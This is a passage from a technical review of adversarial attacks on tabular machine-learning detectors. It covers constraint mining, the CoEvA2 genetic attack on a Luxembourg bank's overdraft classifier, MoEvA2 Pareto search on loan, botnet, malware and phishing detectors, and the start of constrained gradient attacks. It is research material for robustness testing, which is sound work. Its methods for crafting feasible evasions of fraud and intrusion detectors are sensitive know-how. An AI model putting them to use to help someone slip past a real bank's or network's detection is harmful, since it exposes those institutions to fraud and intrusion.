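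Experts can explain and defend the rules they write, but they must write new ones for each dataset. Sheatsley and colleagues wanted a method that needs only examples, so they adapted an algorithm by Leslie Valiant. The algorithm starts with every rule it can express, deletes any that a real record violates, and keeps the rest as the constraint set.

A table with two columns, protocol and service, shows how this works. Suppose the data contain SSH over TCP, the name-lookup service DNS over both TCP and UDP, and the clock service NTP over UDP. The algorithm starts with candidates such as "the protocol is UDP or the service is SSH". The record of DNS over TCP breaks that rule, so the algorithm deletes it. Two rules that matter survive:

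- the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP;
- the protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS.

Together, the remaining rules forbid SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP, and allow everything else. If the data had contained no DNS over TCP, the deleted rule would have been kept, and the constraint set would have forbidden ordinary traffic.

The number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of features. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore cut the intrusion dataset NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11, which lowered their detector's accuracy from 77% to 70%. They learned 5,330 rules from the reduced dataset. They then ran a standard gradient attack and passed its output to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical rules. The solver could change at most 20% of the features, starting with those that satisfied the fewest rules. The other features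 kept the values the attack had given them, so that the record might still evade detection.

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm from database research to mine a different kind of rule, the denial constraint, which lists conditions that cannot all hold together. For example, a web page cannot have 100% of its links empty and 20% of them leading to other sites. The database algorithm keeps a rule as long as no more than 1% of the training records violate it, whereas Valiant's algorithm drops a rule after a single counterexample, so one corrupted record can remove a real constraint.

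A generative model needs no list of rules, because it learns the overall pattern of the data and produces new records that resemble it. Resemblance turns out to be a weak guarantee. Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, trained five such models on six datasets and counted the generated records that broke at least one known constraint. These are their results for the loans and for WiDS, a medical dataset:

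| Model | Loans (LCLD) | Medical records (WiDS) |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN | 100.0% | 98.2% |
| TableGAN | 6.1% | 96.4% |
| CTGAN | 11.8% | 99.9% |
| TVAE | 3.9% | 99.9% |
| GOGGLE | 13.1% | 78.2% |

The review by Dyrmishi and colleagues reports that this work found violations in up to 99% of generated records, though the highest rate in the original results is 100%. On the same loans, one model broke the rules in every record and another in about one in 25, so researchers need to check how often each model breaks them.

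Stoian and colleagues brought every violation rate to zero by adding a layer that repairs each record. The layer goes through the features in a fixed order, works out the lowest and highest value each may take given the earlier ones, and moves any value outside that range to the nearest limit. If the rules are x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ > 5, and the model generates x₁ = 7 and x₂ = 3, the layer keeps the 7 and raises the 3 to just above 5. This version handles only linear inequalities, so it cannot enforce the instalment formula when the amount, rate and term all vary. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) extends the approach to rules that can leave gaps in the set of allowed records, such as rules containing "or". Under its constraints, 47.5% of WGAN's loans and 32.0% of TableGAN's were invalid without the new layer, and none were with it. In the earlier study, the same two models had rates of 100%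 and 6.1% without a repair layer, so the violation rate depends on the rules as well as the model.

In *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning* (2024), Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues turned four tabular generators into attacks. According to the later review, most such generators are still less effective than the best gradient and search attacks.

### Missing rules and false rules

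A constraint set can be wrong in two ways, with opposite effects on a robustness test. If a rule is missing, the set accepts records that could never exist, so the attack can produce them and the detector looks weaker than it is. If a rule is false, the set rejects records that a real attacker could submit, and the detector looks safer than it is. Logicians call the first error unsoundness and the second incompleteness.

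Rules that researchers set themselves can also be false. Simonetto and colleagues limit loan values to the range seen in the training data, so a loan slightly larger than any in that data counts as infeasible. AURORA rejects any categorical feature without an active value, but some datasets drop one column per feature, which makes all zeros a legitimate entry. Silva and colleagues accept this error because the attack methods cannot distinguish legitimate all-zero entries from invalid ones.

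Ben-Tov and colleagues measured both errors on a bank's marketing records. To measure completeness, they took 1,500 genuine records that the mining algorithms had not seen and counted how many each constraint set accepted. To measure soundness, they took accepted records, broke one of four reference rules in each, and counted how many the set rejected.

| Constraint set | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness |
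|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The set from Valiant's algorithm accepts almost every real client, but also more than 90% of the deliberately broken records. The largest set rejects every broken record and 86% of the real ones. Even the chosen compromise rejects nearly 12% of real clients and misses a quarter of the broken rules. These rates do not directly measure attack success, because an attack does not alter records at random.

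The reference rules are also flawed. One requires students to be single and no older than 35, but 0.2% of the records violate it. Another requires clients in administrative jobs to have secondary education. Every record satisfies this rule, but it only reflects a pattern in one bank's data. Administrators can have degrees, so an attacker could break the rule without doing anything impossible.

Someone testing a detector should worry more about false rules than missing ones, because false rules can hide real attacks and make the detector look safer than it is, whereas missing rules only waste some effort on impossible attacks. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore chose the most permissive setting of their algorithm, to model the least restricted attacker. False rules also matter to someone filtering live traffic, because they block or flag legitimate users. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned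 rules from the NSL-KDD training data alone, 1.7% of the unseen test records violated them. On a network with a million flows a day, that rate would flag 17,000. Some violations may reflect real changes in traffic, such as a service starting to use another protocol after the rules were learned, so Sheatsley and colleagues suggest monitoring the violation rate.

The quality of the rules also affects the broader claim that constraints alone make detectors robust. Sheatsley and colleagues found that up to 82% of the examples from a standard gradient attack broke the learned rules. On a phishing dataset, enforcing the rules restored 34% of the detector's accuracy. They counted every record that the solver could not repair as a failed attack, which is right for that attack but does not show that a better one would fail. Ben-Tov and colleagues later attacked phishing detection under rules from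 the same algorithm, and 87.6% of their examples obeyed the rules and evaded detection, compared with at most 60% in the earlier study. They credit the gain mainly to step sizes suited to each feature and to a repair that changes fewer features. Much of the apparent robustness therefore came from the weakness of the earlier attack.

A feature vector that satisfies the constraints may still not correspond to anything real. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 real phishing pages and tried to rebuild them by hand to match the altered feature vectors. At best, they could turn about 55% of the pages into working versions that evaded the detector. Adding the mined denial constraints gave no improvement over just changing as few features as possible. The mining algorithm had found coarse rules, such as that a web address cannot contain more digits than characters, but had missed subtler dependencies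 between the proportions of different kinds of links.

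## A weighted sum of goals, tested on a bank's overdraft system

BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, uses a classifier to decide which customers may overdraw their accounts. With the bank's help, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues attacked this system in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020). They knew of no earlier adversarial attack on an industrial system in finance. Their method, CoEvA2 (Constrained Evolutionary Adversarial Attack), uses a genetic algorithm to minimise a weighted sum of four goals.

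The bank had a practical reason to take part. It had reported that some users were trying to game its models for fraud and money laundering, according to Ghamizi's doctoral thesis, *Multi-objective Robust Machine Learning For Critical Systems With Scarce Data* (2022), which includes the study.

### The overdraft system

When a payment exceeds the customer's balance, the bank's payment software sends a request to the classifier. Approvals take effect automatically, but an employee reviews rejections and can overrule them. An attacker therefore wants a wrong approval.

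The classifier is a random forest, which combines the outputs of separately trained decision trees. It has 500 trees of up to eight levels and uses 46 features from about a dozen sources. The bank labelled 400,000 requests afterwards by whether the customer repaid on time or, for rejected requests, would have. It trained the forest on 275,000 of them and tested it on the other 125,000. Accuracy was 99% on the training data and 80% on the test data.

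The attack could change 16 of the 46 features. Ghamizi's thesis describes seven of these as transaction features that the bank updates in real time, and the other nine as features that identify clients and accounts or take only a few values. The 30 immutable features include summaries of past behaviour and ratings that the bank assigns. This division is debatable, because a customer could improve some of the summaries over several weeks but could hardly change an account identifier, which the attack treats as mutable.

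Outsiders cannot settle the question because a confidentiality agreement covers the features and constraints. Ghamizi and colleagues instead give substitute examples of similar complexity, such as a debt rate that must equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income. They disclose one real constraint, which is that the payment must still exceed the balance, since otherwise there is no overdraft to approve.

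### Why existing attacks failed

Ghamizi and colleagues first tried three existing attacks on the test requests that the forest had classified correctly. One, by Papernot and colleagues, works directly on decision trees and changes feature values until the conditions in the tree give a different result. Ghamizi's team applied it to one tree after another until the forest's decision changed. The other two were projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient, and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. Both need gradients, so Ghamizi's team trained a neural network to imitate the forest, attacked the network and submitted the results to the forest.

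| Attack | Evades | Evades and is feasible | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree attack | 74.86% | 0% | 10.64 |
| PGD | 17.30% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 80.00% | 0% | 0.37 |

None of the altered records satisfied the constraints, even those from PGD, which made the smallest changes. The tree attack's average distance of 10.64 is harder to interpret. The paper defines all 46 features on a scale from 0 to 1, so two records can be at most √46, or about 6.8, apart. Either the attack pushed features outside their ranges or the reported distances are on another scale.

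Adding constraints to the tree attack did not help. The modified version left immutable features unchanged, checked each feature's limits after every change and updated dependent features. It evaded the model on 25.85% of requests and satisfied the constraints on 0.20%, but never did both on the same request.

Another existing attack turns the whole forest into logical formulas for a SAT solver, which could in principle also handle the constraints. Ghamizi and colleagues tried it on HELOC, a public credit dataset with half as many features and simpler rules. After 20 hours, it had found no feasible adversarial examples.

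### Four objectives in one number

CoEvA2 minimises four quantities:

- f₁ = h(x′), the forest's score for the altered request;
- f₂ = ‖x′ − x‖₂, the L2 distance from the original request;
- f₃ = 1 / a(x′), where a(x′) is the overdraft amount requested;
- f₄ = (p₁ + … + pₖ) / k, the average penalty over the k constraints.

The third objective represents the attacker's gain. It falls as the amount rises, so minimising it favours large overdrafts. The algorithm adds the four together as

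2f₁ + f₂ + 100f₃ + 1,000f₄.

Ghamizi and colleagues chose the weights to match the bank's requirements and experience. They gave constraints the largest weight because an infeasible request is useless. The amount came next because it determines how much the bank could lose. They weighted evasion above distance, which they intended only for ranking feasible requests that had already achieved evasion.

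Distance is not limited to that role in a weighted sum, because every term counts from the start. The constraint term is weighted very heavily by comparison. Lowering the score from 0.80 to 0.35 reduces the sum by 0.9, but an average constraint penalty of 0.0009 cancels that gain.

The amount's influence depends on its units. Ghamizi and colleagues describe this term as normalised but do not specify the scale. In plain currency units, raising a request from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers the weighted term from 0.10 to 0.05, which hardly matters beside the score. If amounts instead run from 0 to 1, with 1 standing for a maximum of 100,000, the same increase lowers the term from 10,000 to 5,000, and the amount can outweigh even a severe violation. The four weights alone therefore do not set the order of priority the designers intended.

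### The genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm repeatedly selects, combines and randomly changes candidate solutions. It needs only the forest's scores, not a gradient. It can also include the constraints directly among its objectives, which Cordy, one of CoEvA2's designers, described as an advantage in TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* (2022).

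For each rejected request, CoEvA2 proceeds as follows:

1. It makes 40 copies of the request and gives their 16 mutable features random values. These respect the limits and categories of each feature, but not the relations between features.
2. It obtains the forest's score for each candidate and calculates the weighted sum.
3. It compares candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the lower sum, which leaves 20.
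4. It pairs up the survivors and mixes their feature values to produce 20 new candidates. This step is called crossover.
5. It gives each mutable feature of the new candidates a 1 in 16 chance of a random change, so that on average one feature per candidate changes. This step is called mutation.
6. It combines the 20 survivors with the 20 new candidates and returns to step 2.

After 10,000 generations, the algorithm returns the candidates in the final population that satisfy the constraints. Until then it allows infeasible candidates to survive.

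In the successful runs, the candidates satisfied the constraints after about 100 generations. Within 200 generations, the requested overdraft reached the maximum the system authorises. The average score settled around 0.35, slightly below the threshold, and the average distance around 0.9.

### What each objective contributes

To find out which objectives mattered, Ghamizi and colleagues ran four versions of the algorithm on the same 4,000 requests, picked at random from the 19,274 test requests that the forest had correctly rejected. One version minimised only the violation, another left out the distance, and a third left out the amount. An overdraft counted as relevant if it exceeded 1,000 currency units. The table gives the share of requests for which each version found a suitable record.

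| Result | Violation only | Without distance | Without amount | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 0% | 0% | 100% | 58.9% |
| Evades | 57.15% | 31.18% | 18.79% | 27.1% |
| Feasible and evades | 0% | 0% | 18.79% | 17.2% |
| Feasible, evades and exceeds 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.45% |

Only the full version met all the demands, and it did so for 8.45% of the rejected requests, which corresponds to 338 requests. Ghamizi and colleagues also report more than 13,000 adversarial examples, but this number mostly reflects the population size, since 338 final populations of 40 contain 13,520 candidates. The study therefore found a few hundred vulnerable requests, each with up to 40 variants.

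Leaving out the amount raised the rate of feasible evasions slightly, from 17.2% to 18.79%. But none of these overdrafts exceeded 1,000 units, either because the original requests were small or because the search had reduced them. A test that ignored the attacker's gain would therefore have shown a higher success rate but found none of the overdrafts the bank considered relevant.

Including the amount also reduced the share of requests with a feasible result from 100% to 58.9%, so a weight of 1,000 was not always enough to prioritize the constraints. For the other 41.1%, the search ended without any feasible record, although the original request was always feasible.

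### Why staying close can help feasibility

The designers meant the distance term to rank successful attacks, but without it the search found no feasible records. Ghamizi and colleagues attribute this to the size of the search space. In the version that minimised only the violation, they found records at distances from 0.2 to more than 1,000. They suggest that the distance term keeps the search near the original request, where feasible records are easier to find.

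The original request satisfies every constraint. Suppose a customer repays 500 euros a month from an income of 2,500, which gives a debt rate of 0.20. A random candidate might have repayments of 1,500, an income of 2,000 and a debt rate of 0.35. The rate should be 0.75, so the violation is 0.40. Moving all three values halfway back to the original gives 1,000, 2,250 and 0.275. The correct rate is now 0.444, so the violation falls to 0.169.

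The search could also repair the random candidate by setting the rate to 0.75. But other constraints may use the same feature, so repairing one can break another. Moving towards the original avoids this conflict when all the constraints are linear. For any fraction s between 0 and 1,

v((1 − s)x′ + s·x) ≤ (1 − s) · v(x′).

Moving halfway back to the original therefore at least halves the total violation. This isn't guaranteed for non-linear constraints, where the violation may rise for part of the way before reaching zero at the original.

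Staying close to the original request does not guarantee feasibility. PGD's altered requests were only 0.10 from the originals on average, yet all were infeasible. The distance term guides the search towards a region that contains feasible records, and the penalties then have to guide it to one of them.

The ablation leaves some doubt about how general this effect is. CoEvA2 starts from random values and must first find feasible records, whereas its successor, MoEvA2, starts from exact copies of the original record and so may depend less on the distance term. The version that minimised only the violation may also have run for fewer generations. One passage of the paper gives it the same settings as the full version, but another mentions 1,000 generations instead of 10,000.

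### What the 8.45% depends on

The success rate applies to an attacker with inside knowledge, because CoEvA2 needs the feature list, the constraints and the forest's numerical scores. Ghamizi concludes in the thesis that the bank's feature engineering and internal rules make the attack impractical for someone with reasonable resources, but that it becomes practical once the attacker knows the constraints. An outsider who wanted to mine the constraints from data, as Ben-Tov and colleagues do, would first need a large set of the bank's records.

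The attacker would also need a copy of the model. With 40 candidates in each of 10,000 generations, the search scores up to 400,000 candidates for a single request, about as many requests as the bank's system had processed in 30 months. Reusing the scores of candidates that survive from one generation to the next would cut this to roughly 200,000. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that rate limits and detection mechanisms can hinder an attacker who sends this many queries. No customer could submit so many overdraft requests unnoticed, but the bank can query its own model freely, so the method suits internal testing better than fraud.

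Even internal testing was slow. The full version took about 24 days to test 4,000 requests on roughly six processor cores. That is 8.6 minutes per request, or 1.7 hours for each vulnerable request it found. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that 200 generations may be enough for a carefully chosen request, which would cut the time to about 10 seconds. But they base this on successful runs, and a tester does not know in advance which runs will succeed. For neural networks, *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) combines gradient steps with search and reports being up to five times more efficient than other attacks.

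Ghamizi and colleagues ran the algorithm only once on each request. With 4,000 requests, the average success rate has a sampling margin of only about 0.9 percentage points, but a single run cannot show whether a failed attack would succeed on a second attempt. They acknowledge that repeated runs or more search time could improve the results, so the true share of vulnerable requests may be higher than 8.45%.

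The 8.45% rate is hard to compare with others, partly because the study sets no limit on distance, so the figure is not a joint success rate as defined for attacks with a fixed budget. The study also rewards ever larger amounts without considering that an overdraft at the system's maximum might attract attention. However, the bank's staff verified many of the adversarial examples, which is usually not possible with public datasets. The bank could also use the examples to retrain the forest, a defence discussed in a later section.

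The weights came from experts at one bank, and another lender might rank the goals differently. Ghamizi and colleagues also tried an automatic search for better weights and a Pareto version of the algorithm. They report that both brought only limited improvement, but give no figures. Other researchers can't rerun the original experiment because the data are private, so the public code uses Lending Club loans instead.

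The 2020 paper describes the algorithm as generic enough to adapt to other systems. But Simonetto and colleagues, including three of CoEvA2's designers, later judged that attacks of this kind would need drastic changes to all their components to work in another domain.

The attack's success also depends on the type of model. In a later test at the same bank, Simonetto attacked five kinds of neural network with a newer constrained attack. The dataset held 1,093,587 records that the bank sorts into accepted and rejected, though Simonetto does not say whether they were overdraft requests. The attack reduced accuracy on records that should be rejected from 73.9% to 8.1% for a network called VIME, but only from 73.4% to 73.0% for one called STG.

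## Pareto search and the trade-offs it exposes

CoEvA2 depends on four weights that came from experts at one bank. Its successor, MoEvA2 (Multi-Objective Evolutionary Adversarial Attack, or MOEVA in later papers), has no weights. Simonetto and colleagues dropped the overdraft amount, which has no counterpart in network traffic, and ranked candidates by dominance on the other three objectives: score, L2 distance and total constraint violation. An attack succeeds only if a single candidate has a score below t, a distance of at most ε and a violation of zero.

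### One generation, step by step

The search starts with a population of identical copies of the original record. Each generation then has five steps:

1. **Parents.** MoEvA2 picks pairs of candidates from the population. The main text of the paper describes contests that the dominant candidate wins, but the appendix describes a random choice.
2. **Crossover.** It cuts both parents' lists of features at the same two places and swaps the stretch in between.
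3. **Mutation.** It changes some of the children's mutable features at random, with small changes more likely than large ones. Immutable features stay as they are, and every value stays within its permitted range.
4. **Non-dominated sorting.** It adds the children to the population and puts every candidate that no other dominates into a first front. It sets these aside, finds the non-dominated candidates among the rest for a second front, and so on.
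5. **Survival.** It keeps whole fronts, starting with the first, until the next one no longer fits. Reference directions, explained below, decide which members of that front take the remaining places.

The survival step comes from an existing algorithm called R-NSGA-III.

An invented botnet flow has 10 packets and 12,000 bytes and lasts 20 seconds. Under the one constraint used here, from the CTU-13 data, a packet holds at most 1,500 bytes, so 10 packets hold at most 15,000. Distance and violation are calculated with packets divided by 100, bytes by 100,000 and seconds by 100. After a few generations, a population of four might consist of flows 1 to 4 below, which then produce flows 5 to 8.

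| Flow | Packets | Bytes | Seconds | Score | Distance | Violation | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 10 | 12,000 | 20 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | First |
| 2 | 20 | 12,000 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | First |
| 3 | 20 | 27,000 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0 | Second |
| 4 | 10 | 12,000 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0 | Second |
| 5 (from 3 and 4) | 20 | 12,000 | 30 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0 | First |
| 6 (from 3 and 4) | 10 | 27,000 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.12 | First |
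| 7 (from 1 and 2) | 10 | 16,000 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.01 | First |
| 8 (from 1 and 2) | 25 | 12,000 | 20 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0 | Second |

Crossover swaps the byte counts of flows 3 and 4. One child has 20 packets and 12,000 bytes and lasts 20 seconds, which mutation extends to 30 seconds to give flow 5. The other child, flow 6, is not mutated. It has 27,000 bytes in 10 packets, which is impossible, although both of its parents are feasible. Simonetto and colleagues argue that crossover helps to preserve the constraints because children keep their parents' values. That is true of rules about a single feature, but a child can violate a rule that links several features when the values come from different parents.

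Flows 1 and 2 differ only in packet count, so swapping it produces the same two flows. Mutation alone produced the differences in flows 7 and 8.

Flow 5 dominates flows 3, 4 and 8. No flow dominates any of the other five, so the first front has five members for four places. To choose among them, the algorithm uses reference directions, each representing one balance of the three objectives. It rescales the objectives to a common range, assigns each candidate to the nearest direction, and favours candidates whose directions have few survivors so far.

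Suppose there are four directions: three for candidates that are poor only on score, only on distance or only on violation, and one for candidates equally poor on all three. Flows 1, 2 and 7 belong to the score direction because they are close to the original and nearly or fully feasible but have high scores. Flow 5 is nearest to the distance direction and flow 6 to the balanced one. The algorithm therefore keeps flows 5 and 6, then flow 1 as the best match for the score direction, and picks flow 2 or 7 at random for the last place. The real attack uses many more directions, and Simonetto and colleagues cite a method for spacing them evenly.

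With a threshold of 0.5 and a distance limit of 0.20, flow 5 is already a successful attack. Flow 6 fails two conditions but survives because it has the lowest score. A later mutation might add the packets it needs.

### Starting from copies

In the first generation, crossover has no effect because all the parents are the same, so all the variety comes from mutation. The population spreads outwards from a point where distance and violation are both zero. CoEvA2 instead starts from random points scattered over the whole space, which usually break several relations at once.

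Starting from copies has a drawback, particularly against tree ensembles. If a mutation changes a feature by too little to cross any of the trees' cut-off values, the score stays the same while the distance rises. The original then dominates the new candidate, even if the candidate is closer to the next step in the score. Random starting points would fall on many different steps. Simonetto and colleagues give no figures for the preliminary experiments in which copies did better.

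### Population, generations and distance limits

The 2021 paper gives no population size. *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, by three of the same researchers, lists a population of 200 with 100 children per generation and reports reusing the settings proposed for the original attack. At that rate, 100 generations create 10,000 candidates for each record, compared with about 200,000 in a full CoEvA2 run.

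Simonetto and colleagues used 100 generations for most datasets. Against their neural network for LCLD, the Lending Club loans, the attack succeeded on 84% of records after 12 generations, and going from 100 to 200 generations only raised the rate from 97.48% to 98.45%. CTU-13 was much harder. After 100 generations, only 12.92% of attacks had succeeded and the scores were still falling slowly. The rate reached 99.48% after 500 generations and 100% after 1,000, so they used 1,000 for that dataset.

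They also set different distance limits, 4.0 for CTU-13 and 0.2 for the other datasets. With features scaled from 0 to 1, switching a single yes-or-no feature moves a record a distance of 1. A limit of 0.2 therefore rules out any change to a yes-or-no feature or a one-hot encoded category, while a limit of 4.0 allows up to 16 yes-or-no features to switch.

### Reachable separately, but not together

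Besides models for loans and botnet flows, Simonetto and colleagues attacked random forests that detect malware (1,308 files) and phishing addresses (1,129 URLs). They report three rates for each detector. A record counts as "feasible" if the search found a candidate that satisfies the constraints and the distance limit, and as "evades" if it found one that the detector misclassifies, feasible or not. Joint success requires a single candidate that does both. The last column below divides joint success by evasion.

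| Detector | Feasible | Evades | Joint success | Joint success as share of evasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, loans (LCLD) | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% | 98% |
| Neural network, botnets (CTU-13) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest, loans (LCLD) | 99.98% | 61.84% | 41.51% | 67% |
| Random forest, botnets (CTU-13) | 100% | 7.62% | 5.41% | 71% |
| Random forest, malware | 100% | 100% | 39.30% | 39% |
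| Random forest, phishing URLs | 100% | 32.06% | 31.89% | 99% |

The feasibility column alone is a poor measure of the attack, since an unchanged copy of the original record would pass. Comparing evasion with joint success is more informative.

For each of the 1,308 malware files, the search found a candidate that evaded the detector and a candidate that was feasible, but for 794 files no candidate was both. Someone who saw only the two separate rates of 100% would conclude that every file had a feasible candidate that evaded the detector. The joint success rate cannot exceed either separate rate, but it can be zero even when both are 100%.

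The phishing detector has a similar joint rate for a different reason. The search evaded it on only 362 of the 1,129 URLs, but 360 of those also had a feasible evasion. The classifier itself stops most attacks, and the constraints stop only two more. The loan forest is in between, since the search found an evasion but no feasible one for about a fifth of all loans.

A gap between the two rates does not prove that no feasible evasion exists, because the search may have stopped too early, as it did on CTU-13 with 100 generations. The malware attack had 100 generations to explore 24,222 features, so 39.30% could be too low. It could also be too high, because the constraint set has only seven relations between features and treats all but 88 features as mutable, so some files counted as feasible might not run. The paper doesn't say whether the evasion rate respects the distance limit. If the rate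 ignores that limit, part of the gap comes from distance and not from the constraints.

Even the evasion rate can understate a model's weaknesses. The tree attack by Papernot and colleagues, which ignores constraints, evaded the CTU-13 forest on 13.02% of flows, compared with 7.62% for MoEvA2. None of the tree attack's evasions was feasible, but they show that MoEvA2 had not found every way to evade the forest.

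For the CTU-13 forest, the paper gives the number of attacked flows as 389, but neither 7.62% nor 5.41% corresponds to a whole number of flows out of 389. The percentages match 31 and 22 out of 407, roughly the number of botnet flows in the whole test set. If the experiment used all of these, some of the 22 "successes" may be flows that the forest had already missed before the attack.

### How much the rates depend on the model and the budget

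The loan network and the loan forest rank good and bad loans equally well (both have an AUROC, a standard measure of ranking quality, of 0.72), but joint success is 97.48% on the network and 41.51% on the forest. Performance on ordinary records therefore doesn't indicate how well a detector will withstand attack. The forest's stepped score probably makes the search harder, for the reason given above. If so, part of the forest's advantage comes from a weakness of the attack.

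Results also vary between neural networks. In the comparison by Nishad and colleagues described earlier, MoEvA2 succeeded on only 19.4% of loans, although it created about 9,600 candidates per record and had a distance limit of 0.4, twice the original. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* tested five network designs on the loans with a limit of 0.5. MoEvA2 cut accuracy from 68.3% to 0.8% on RLN, but only from 66.4% to 55.4% on STG.

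The table gives robust accuracy on CTU-13 botnet flows for the same five designs as the number of generations rises, using results from Simonetto's thesis. The experiment used a hybrid that runs a gradient attack before MoEvA2, but the gradient attack achieved nothing on this dataset, so MoEvA2 caused all the losses in accuracy.

| Network | No attack | 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
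| TabNet | 96.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 76.0% | 40.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 95.8% | 94.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

RLN appears robust after 100 generations of search, but not after 200. TabTransformer and STG withstand 1,000 generations. They may be robust, or their scores may change too little near the original records to guide the search. An evaluator should increase the number of generations until the success rate levels off, and still treat a low rate as provisional.

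### Weights or Pareto ranking

Ghamizi and colleagues thought Pareto ranking was unlikely to make a major difference when constraints are as interdependent as the bank's. They had tried it with an older algorithm, NSGA-II, and seen little improvement. Simonetto and colleagues respond that MoEvA2 needs no parameter tuning or expert domain knowledge.

The claim about weights is fair, since MoEvA2 used the same three objectives for loans, botnets, malware and phishing. But experts still have to write the constraints, and the attack needs tuning. Its designers raised the number of generations tenfold for CTU-13 after a trial run failed. *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, by the same researchers, lists MoEvA2's many settings, such as population size and mutation rate, as a drawback.

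The published success rates cannot settle which ranking method is better, because the two attacks differ in almost everything else.

| | CoEvA2 | MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | One bank's random forest | Networks and forests on four public datasets |
| Objectives | Four, in a weighted sum | Three, ranked by dominance |
| Starting population | Random values | Copies of the original |
| Population size | 40 | 200 |
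| New candidates per generation | 20 | 100 |
| Generations | 10,000 | 100 or 1,000 |
| Distance limit | None | 0.2 or 4.0 |

A fair comparison between Pareto search and a weighted sum would change only the rule that ranks candidates. Both versions would attack the same records and detector under the same constraints, threshold and distance limit. They would start from the same population, use the same crossover and mutation, and submit the same number of candidates to the detector. Each would run several times with different random seeds, since a single run may succeed or fail by luck. Candidates submitted while choosing weights should count towards the weighted sum's total, and those submitted while choosing reference directions or population size should count towards the Pareto version's.

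The NSGA-II trial comes closest to this, though it has four objectives instead of MoEvA2's three. On present evidence, the best argument for Pareto ranking is that a tester can move to a new dataset without finding new weights. Nobody has shown that ranking finds more feasible evasions than well-chosen weights do. MoEvA2's high success rates may be due as much to starting from copies of the original input as to the ranking.

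### Using the whole front

Because MoEvA2 returns its entire last population, an evaluator can check the candidates against other thresholds and distance limits. In the example above, flow 5 evades a threshold of 0.50. If the operator lowered the threshold to 0.40, only flow 6 would still evade it, and flow 6 is infeasible. The lower threshold would stop every feasible attack found so far, and the operator could weigh that against the extra false alarms. A new search aimed at the lower threshold might find others.

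Over many records, the same approach gives a curve of success against distance. On the loan network, Simonetto and colleagues saw no significant improvement in MoEvA2's success rate beyond a distance limit of 0.2. On CTU-13, the results were similar for every limit from 0.5 to 8, so the botnet detector's failure does not depend on which limit in that range the researchers chose.

Near misses are useful too. Flow 6 has a very low score but breaks one rule, because 27,000 bytes need at least 18 packets. Raising the packet count to 18 would make it feasible at a distance of 0.26, and the evaluator could then rescore it. In a payment system, a near miss may break a rule that the software is supposed to check but doesn't, in which case the record that the evaluator had counted as impossible would be a working attack. Since the third objective sums all the violations, the evaluator has to look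 up the separate penalties to find out which rule was broken.

A Pareto front can cover many trade-offs and still contain only one kind of attack. Twenty candidates might cover every balance of score and distance just by lengthening the flow by different amounts, without revealing a second weakness in packet counts. Dong and colleagues distinguish trade-offs between objectives from diversity of behaviour, and point to quality-diversity methods, which group candidates by behaviour and keep the best of each kind. Someone testing a fraud detector could keep the best attack that changes the amount and the best one that changes the timing.

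Researchers have made little use of the Pareto front. The published success rates record only whether each population contains at least one success. When Simonetto and colleagues retrained their detectors, they used only the example from each population that the model misclassified most confidently.

### Multi-objective attacks since 2025

Recent work on tabular models, including the comparison by Nishad and colleagues, tends to reuse MoEvA2. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses it in the hybrid attack against large pretrained models for tables and calls it the state of the art among search-based attacks that respect domain constraints. The three objectives are the same as in 2021.

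*MOS-Attack* (2025), a newer multi-objective attack, uses different objectives, which are several loss functions that each measure the model's error in a different way. It searches for a set of examples that together score well on all the losses, because an example that barely raises one loss may raise another sharply. Such an attack could find evasions that an attack using a single loss would miss. It would still need a distance limit and a way to handle constraints before it could test a fraud or intrusion detector.

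Ben-Tov and colleagues avoid ranking trade-offs by handling the demands in stages. Their attack first looks for an evasion that takes little effort, then projects it onto the constraints mined from the data. This returns one example per record instead of a Pareto front. The attack also works only if the example still evades detection after the projection, and Simonetto and colleagues' attempt to correct finished examples with a solver had failed at this point on CTU-13.

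## Gradient attacks with penalties and repair, and their combination with search

MoEvA2 has to score thousands of candidates for each record because it uses only the detector's score. If the detector is a neural network, an attack that follows its gradient can finish in seconds. The main difficulty is making such an attack produce records that could exist.

### From PGD to C-PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats one update:

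x′ ← Π(x′ + α · sign(∇ℓ)).

Here ℓ is the detector's loss on the malicious record, ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the mutable features, and α is the step size. Each mutable feature moves by α in the direction that raises the loss. If the record then lies more than ε from the original, Π projects it back to distance ε.

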